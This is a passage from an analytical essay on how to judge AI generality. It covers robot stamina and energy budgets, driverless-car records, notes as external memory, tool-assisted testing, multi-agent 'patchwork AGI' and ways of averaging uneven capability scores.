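
2,300 watt-hours ÷ 5 hours = 460 watts

An adult doing light physical work uses roughly 200 kilocalories an hour, or about 230 watts. She stores some 2,000 kilocalories as carbohydrate in her muscles and liver, almost exactly what the robot's battery holds. She can also draw on fat, and ten kilograms of it hold about 77,000 kilocalories.

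| | Humanoid robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Power during light work | 460 W | about 230 W |
| Main store for quick use | 2.3 kWh | about 2.3 kWh |
| Hours of work from that store | 5 | 10 |
| Further reserve | none | about 90 kWh |
| Energy for an eight-hour shift | 3.7 kWh | 1.9 kWh |

The robot thus needs one battery change or a recharge to get through a shift, while the person could work the shift without eating lunch. Their energy use is closer over a whole day, because the robot can switch itself off while the person still uses about 90 watts when resting and sleeping, which brings her total to about 3.3 kWh. With five batteries, the robot could also work around the clock, which no person can do for long.

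These are round figures for one robot and one kind of work, and running takes much more power than folding towels. TianYi 2.0 runs for a little over two hours on a charge, which is plenty for a 30-minute competition but only a quarter of a shift. Second Thoughts argues that battery life probably won't hold robots back, because users can swap packs, put chargers in the floor or have the robot pull a cable from a larger battery on wheels. The energy budget supports this for a hotel or a factory, but less so for a mountain rescue, where a person can keep going on her body's reserves.

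### Heat, wear and falls

Nearly all the energy a robot uses in light work becomes heat. Second Thoughts estimates that a human-sized robot gives off about twice as much heat as a person, in line with the budget above, and describes overheating as a serious obstacle to continuous work. People cool themselves by sweating. Evaporating a liter of sweat removes about 670 watt-hours of heat, so a robot that could sweat would need to evaporate about 0.7 liters an hour to shed 460 watts.

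Carrying things makes a robot's motors heat up more. An electric motor needs current to hold a load even if nothing moves, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. A robot that carries two shopping bags instead of one may therefore produce about four times as much heat in the motors that bear the load. Liquid cooling can help. The Honor robot that won a half-marathon used a liquid-cooling system that the company largely developed itself, and an Honor engineer told PBS (2026) that the technology might be useful in industry.

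Unlike human bodies, which repair much of the damage that work does to them, robots wear out. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position. A half-hour competition would not reveal such a gradual fault. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told AP that true progress would show in warehouses and factories, where robots "do work autonomously for hours".

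A robot on two legs can also fall, whereas one on wheels usually stays up but can't climb stairs. Fauna Robotics' robot could walk on almost every surface but had trouble with a very rough carpet, so its developers bought more carpets to train it on. Falling has become less of a problem. In *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), an engineer on the Tiangong robots says that falls are normal in competition and that the team trains its robots to get up quickly. That is enough on a racetrack, but a robot that falls while carrying soup or beside a child can cause harm before it gets up.

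### Driving as one broad skill

Driverless cars have worked in public for far longer than humanoids, so their record shows how a machine performs one physical skill all day. By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported that month that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving injuries than comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the sample is very large.

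On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

Both findings can be true because an injury rate is an average over millions of mostly ordinary miles, where a machine that never gets tired, drunk or distracted has an advantage. Unexpected closures are rare, so they barely affect the average, but handling them requires understanding what other people are doing. Most human drivers would see why two police cars were moving slowly side by side. Since the cars share their software, several of them can make the same mistake on the same day.

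Driving involves many different situations but few movements, little more than steering, accelerating and braking. A human driver can also get out, ask a worker about the detour and change a tire. Waymo's system avoids injuries better than human drivers do, but after years of development and hundreds of millions of miles, it still does none of these things.

### Stamina and intelligence

One could object that all this measures engineering instead of intelligence. That is true of batteries, heat and worn parts, since a robot is no smarter with a fresh battery, and a person who tires easily because of an illness is no less intelligent. It is also true of much of the athletics, where better motors and longer legs can win a race, so the sprint record would be weak evidence about whether machines can think.

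However, working for a long time also takes memory and judgment. After fetching the parcel, the robot in the household event had to remember which clothes it had already folded. A robot doing such chores also has to notice a dropped sock, decide whether to go back for it, and recharge before its battery runs out. A new battery can fix a robot that has run out of power, which is an engineering fault, but it won't stop the robot from folding the same shirts twice because it forgot it had already done them.

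The effects of software and hardware are easier to separate when competitors use the same robot. Booster Robotics (2026) announced that 38 of the 59 teams at RoboCup 2026, a robot soccer tournament, used its robots. The top three teams in the middle division all used the same model, so the differences between them came mainly from their software.

BEHAVIOR tests robots in simulation, which removes almost all hardware problems, such as drained batteries and worn joints. Human operators have completed all 100 tasks using the simulated robot's two grippers. The second-placed system in 2026 still failed to finish 59% of its runs, on tasks that take a person about six minutes.

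## Whether tools, notes and separate systems count towards generality

In the BEHAVIOR simulation, a language model that planned for a set of trained robot policies finished far more household tasks than a single robot model. Two observers who agree on that result could still disagree about whether the combination is a more general robot or two narrow programs linked together. People disagree in the same way about notes, which can stand in for memory, and about averages, which can hide a missing ability.

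### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a system's strengths to cover for a severe weakness. Their main example is using a very long context window in place of lasting memory. A programmer can load a whole codebase into the window and get answers that seem to draw on memory of the project. But processing so much text is expensive and can overload the model's attention, and they argue that the method fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Khoja and Hiscott also consider the method impractical over weeks or months.

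Their other example is the use of search in place of recall, which they think hides two faults. Models can't reliably recall facts they learned in training, and they have no growing record of private experience. An internet search can find the date of a battle, but not what a client said last Tuesday. Developers can let the system search private documents too, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieving facts from a database doesn't replace a memory connected to everything else the system knows.

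As a remedy, they suggest adding a small module of extra weights that keeps changing with experience. They want what the system learns to shape its later thinking, and they doubt that retrieved text does this well enough. They can't be objecting to all added parts, since the module would also be added to the original model.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that things outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. One of its examples is the video game *Tetris*, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about a second. Players therefore press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shapes, people would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason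 to treat turning them on a screen differently.

Clark and Chalmers then apply the argument to memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, also hears about it, looks up the address in a notebook and goes. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

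The notebook counts because Otto always carries it, rarely acts without consulting it, easily finds what he needs in it, and trusts what he reads. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this matters. A guidebook he consulted once would not count. They answer the objection that someone could take the notebook away by noting that Inga's memory can fail too, for instance when she is drunk.

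In 2001 the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a resource can contribute to a thinking process without being part of it, however close the connection. Their objection matters for deciding what counts as part of a mind, but less for deciding which human abilities a machine has. If the notes work, the whole system can remember, even if the language model inside it can't.

### When notes are enough

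Suppose a chat assistant's software puts the line "user is allergic to sesame" at the start of every conversation. The note is always there, the model can read it at once, and the user supplied the information herself. If the model acts on it whenever she asks for a recipe, the system remembers her allergy by Clark and Chalmers' standard. People also rely on notes to keep others safe, as when a host writes a guest's allergy on the kitchen calendar.

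To remember a fact, an agent must retrieve it as well as store it. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave AI agents a task with five facts to recall and a context window too small to hold the whole conversation. Agents built on four GPT-5-class models recalled none of the facts without an external store and averaged between 3.6 and 4.8 with one. Every fact they missed was in the store, but they read the store only once per run, and that reading returned at most eight of the up to 17 items they had saved. Duplicate notes had crowded out useful ones, and when the software blocked duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.

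Otto's notebook would have failed in the same way if he had filled it but read only one page. *The Library Theorem* (2026) adds that a model may ignore its files because it "already knows" the answer, and so rely on its weights alone. The system in Continual Learning Bench also failed to use what it had stored when it decided that its relevant notes on patient survival didn't apply.

A person cannot learn to swim from notes alone. Otto could copy a swimming manual into his notebook, carry it everywhere and trust every word, and he would still be unable to swim. Clark and Chalmers can accept this, because their argument about Otto concerns beliefs, and a manual does not give him the skill that a swimmer gets from practice. A robot has the same problem if its only record of how to open a jar is the sentence "ease off when it starts to turn". A recording of the movement helps more, as it did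 for Generalist's robot, but it does not replace practice on a hundred more jars.

Much office work falls between facts that a note can record, such as an allergy, and skills that take practice, such as swimming. An assistant who has edited a columnist's work for a year can tell which jokes she will cut. A note that she dislikes puns would help a new assistant, but he still wouldn't know what to do with a dry remark about her mother. A model that could consult all the old drafts and corrections might work it out. Only a test on new columns can show whether it does. If the test showed an improvement, that would be good evidence that the notes had passed on some skill as well as facts.

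The contortion argument holds for skills and for experience too extensive to fit in notes, but it is too strict about simple facts that the system reliably finds and uses. Requiring a change to the weights for those facts would define memory partly by how information is stored.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Much of what users see depends on software outside the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability came without any change to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They failed to coordinate at first but played reasonably once they had explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

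Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together, and a score for the model alone would not show how the product performs. The human brain also has specialized parts, and psychologists normally test the whole person.

They acknowledge the awkward result that a model would become more intelligent when someone improved its harness, which is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet, questions about historical events measure its ability to search instead of its memory.

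They say that people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools as the machine. That is fair, and it changes which tasks are informative. An ordinary adult with a notebook can keep sixty names for a year, so we learn little when a machine does the same with a file. A better test would be whether the person and the machine each use the right name when they unexpectedly meet a colleague in a supermarket.

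Publishing results with and without tools would serve both purposes, just as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores together were more informative than either alone.

### Adding up a company's systems

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and Waymo, so one company has language models, robot models and a driving system. Together these systems cover a wide range of what people do. They might one day collectively match people at every task on a long list, even if no single system came close.

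Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of cooperating agents, which they call a "patchwork AGI". In their example of producing a financial report, one agent coordinates the work, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to look for trends. Dividing the work gets around the limits of each agent, such as a small context window or a lack of tools. They credit an earlier version of the idea to Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services than from a single agent.

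This is a good reason to count the group when the question is what work AI can do. An employer who needs the report doesn't care how many models produced it. Testing the agents one at a time could also miss new abilities in the group. According to *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), better routing and communication could create such abilities without any change in the group's members.

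Tomašev and colleagues would count a group of AI agents as a patchwork AGI if it routinely succeeded, across a broad enough range of mental tasks, at things no member can do alone. The group could hire people for narrow jobs, including physical ones, as long as the AI agents set the goals and coordinated the work, though they call this AGI "in a weaker sense". That sense is too weak for comparing machines with human generality. A system that pays someone to make coffee has shown that it can organize the job, but the worker supplies the dexterity.

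A person also applies a lesson from one situation to others more widely than a group of separate systems does. For example, a woman's car slides on ice as she drives to work. Without being told that the skid is relevant to anything else, she then walks carefully across the car park, phones her father to tell him to stay indoors, and on the way home buys salt for her steps.

If a driving system detected ice on a road, a delivery robot made by the same company might still step onto it at full speed, and the company's chat assistant might still recommend a bicycle ride. Engineers could connect the systems, although linking five of them directly in both directions would take 20 one-way links, and a shared message board would need fewer. Deciding what to pass on is harder, because the robot would use the information to adjust how it walks, while the assistant would use it to adjust its advice.

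Language models make this easier because they can turn many kinds of information into messages that other models can read. But a sentence about ice leaves out the changes in pressure from which a walker senses that her foot is about to slip. Developers can sometimes combine skills more fully by training one model on the work of specialist models, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.7, and there is then less reason to call them separate systems.

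Common ownership is therefore a poor reason to count several systems as one. *Institutional AI* (2026), citing work by Riedl and colleagues, notes that groups of agents do well when they act as an integrated unit, with shared goals and different contributions from each member. Clark and Chalmers similarly suggest that one partner in a very close couple may store some of the other's beliefs if there is enough trust, reliance and access.

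A practical test of whether a group of AI systems counts as one would be to give it an unfamiliar job that needs more than one of them, without an engineer adding connections for that job, and check whether what one system learned changed how the others behaved. Google DeepMind's reasoning model and its robot controller are more plausibly one system than a chatbot and a driverless car are, because they work together on every task.

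The comparison also has to match individuals with individuals or groups with groups. A hospital can perform surgery, cook 500 lunches and repair a boiler, but that doesn't show that its surgeon can do all three. If all of a company's AI systems are counted together, the natural comparison is with a company's human staff. Comparing those systems with one person can help decide whether they could replace her, but it doesn't show that any one of them has her range of abilities.

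### One number for a jagged profile

Even for one system, someone has to decide how to summarize very uneven abilities. Take an invented system that scores 81 out of 100 for writing, mathematics and planning, but only 1 for lasting memory. The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is

(81 + 81 + 81 + 1) ÷ 4 = 61

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root:

(81 × 81 × 81 × 1)<sup>1/4</sup> = 27

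The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, penalises low scores even more heavily. The table shows the effect of adding 15 points to the writing or memory score.

| Writing, mathematics, planning, memory | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81, 81, 81, 1 | 61 | 27 | 4 |
| 96, 81, 81, 1 | 65 | 28 | 4 |
| 81, 81, 81, 16 | 65 | 54 | 40 |

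The 15 points raise the arithmetic mean by the same amount wherever they go, but they raise the geometric mean by one point if they go to writing and double it if they go to memory. Choosing an average therefore means judging whether strengths can make up for a weakness.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one average by combining a whole family of them. For scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>n</sub>*, each member of the family is

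*M<sub>p</sub>* = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>*) ÷ *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Lower values of *p* give the weakest ability more influence. Fourati's coherence score is the average of *M<sub>p</sub>* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

Fourati applied it to the ten domain scores from *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5 scored 24% and GPT-4 scored 7%, while their simple averages in the original paper were 57% and 27%. He concludes that the simple average overstates progress, because high scores in some domains hide GPT-5's zero for memory storage.

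GPT-5's coherence score of 24% depends heavily on the value used in place of zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one hundredth instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the coherence score to about 36%, although GPT-5's memory would be no better.

The score also depends on how finely the test designers divide abilities. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning when its points from the domain's five parts are added up, but it scored zero on one part, adaptation. Fourati shows that a geometric mean of the five parts would give it about 5%. If the categories were narrow enough, almost every person would score zero on something, perhaps juggling or singing in tune.

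Strict averages can produce odd rankings too. Fourati simulated a version of GPT-5 whose only improvement was a score of 30% for memory storage. His formula would give this version about 55%, but would give a system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storage only about 38%. That ranking makes sense for a job that requires learning over several months, but not for one made up of separate mathematics questions.

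Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2. Fourati cites these results as outside support because they are closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to its simple average. This is weak evidence, because an easier benchmark would have matched the simple average better. The coherence score is useful as a warning that a system's abilities are uneven, but it doesn't measure how much of human intelligence the system has.

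### Whether the weakest ability limits the rest

Some tasks allow a strong ability to make up for a weak one, while others can't be done if any one of the necessary abilities is too weak. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. Someone who forgets to do things at the right time can compensate with careful planning, but excellent spatial reasoning won't let someone drive if she has never learned the movements.

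Their statistical model treats these as two ends of a scale, controlled by a single setting. Suppose a task needs two abilities, and a system is two units above the required level in one and two units below it in the other. If the abilities compensate fully, the surplus and shortfall average to zero, which in a simple version of the model means a 50% chance of success. If the weaker ability sets the limit, the chance is about 12%.

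Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields which abilities their work required. The systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families, so switching to a rival model may not remove a weakness. The researchers used a weighted geometric mean to rate how well each system suits a job. They present the ratings as a guide to what is worth trying, not as the probability that a system will succeed. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that researchers still need to establish how weaknesses in particular faculties affect real-world work.

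Robot tests from 2026 show both patterns. In Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test, some models got around their poor grasping by pressing the box between the robot's palms. That workaround wasn't possible with the dishes, so poor grasping decided the outcome of that task.

Compensating also requires a system to notice its own weakness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who gets a D halfway through a course and then works harder. It found no such self-correction when Claude Code played a chess endgame, even with tools and feedback, but it allows that a later model might fix that particular failure. The strongest models now take better notes in *Earthborne Rangers*, which suggests that some have learned to compensate for what their weights don't retain. However, they can see from the game's score how they are doing, while a columnist's assistant may have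 to notice from one deleted joke that something is wrong.
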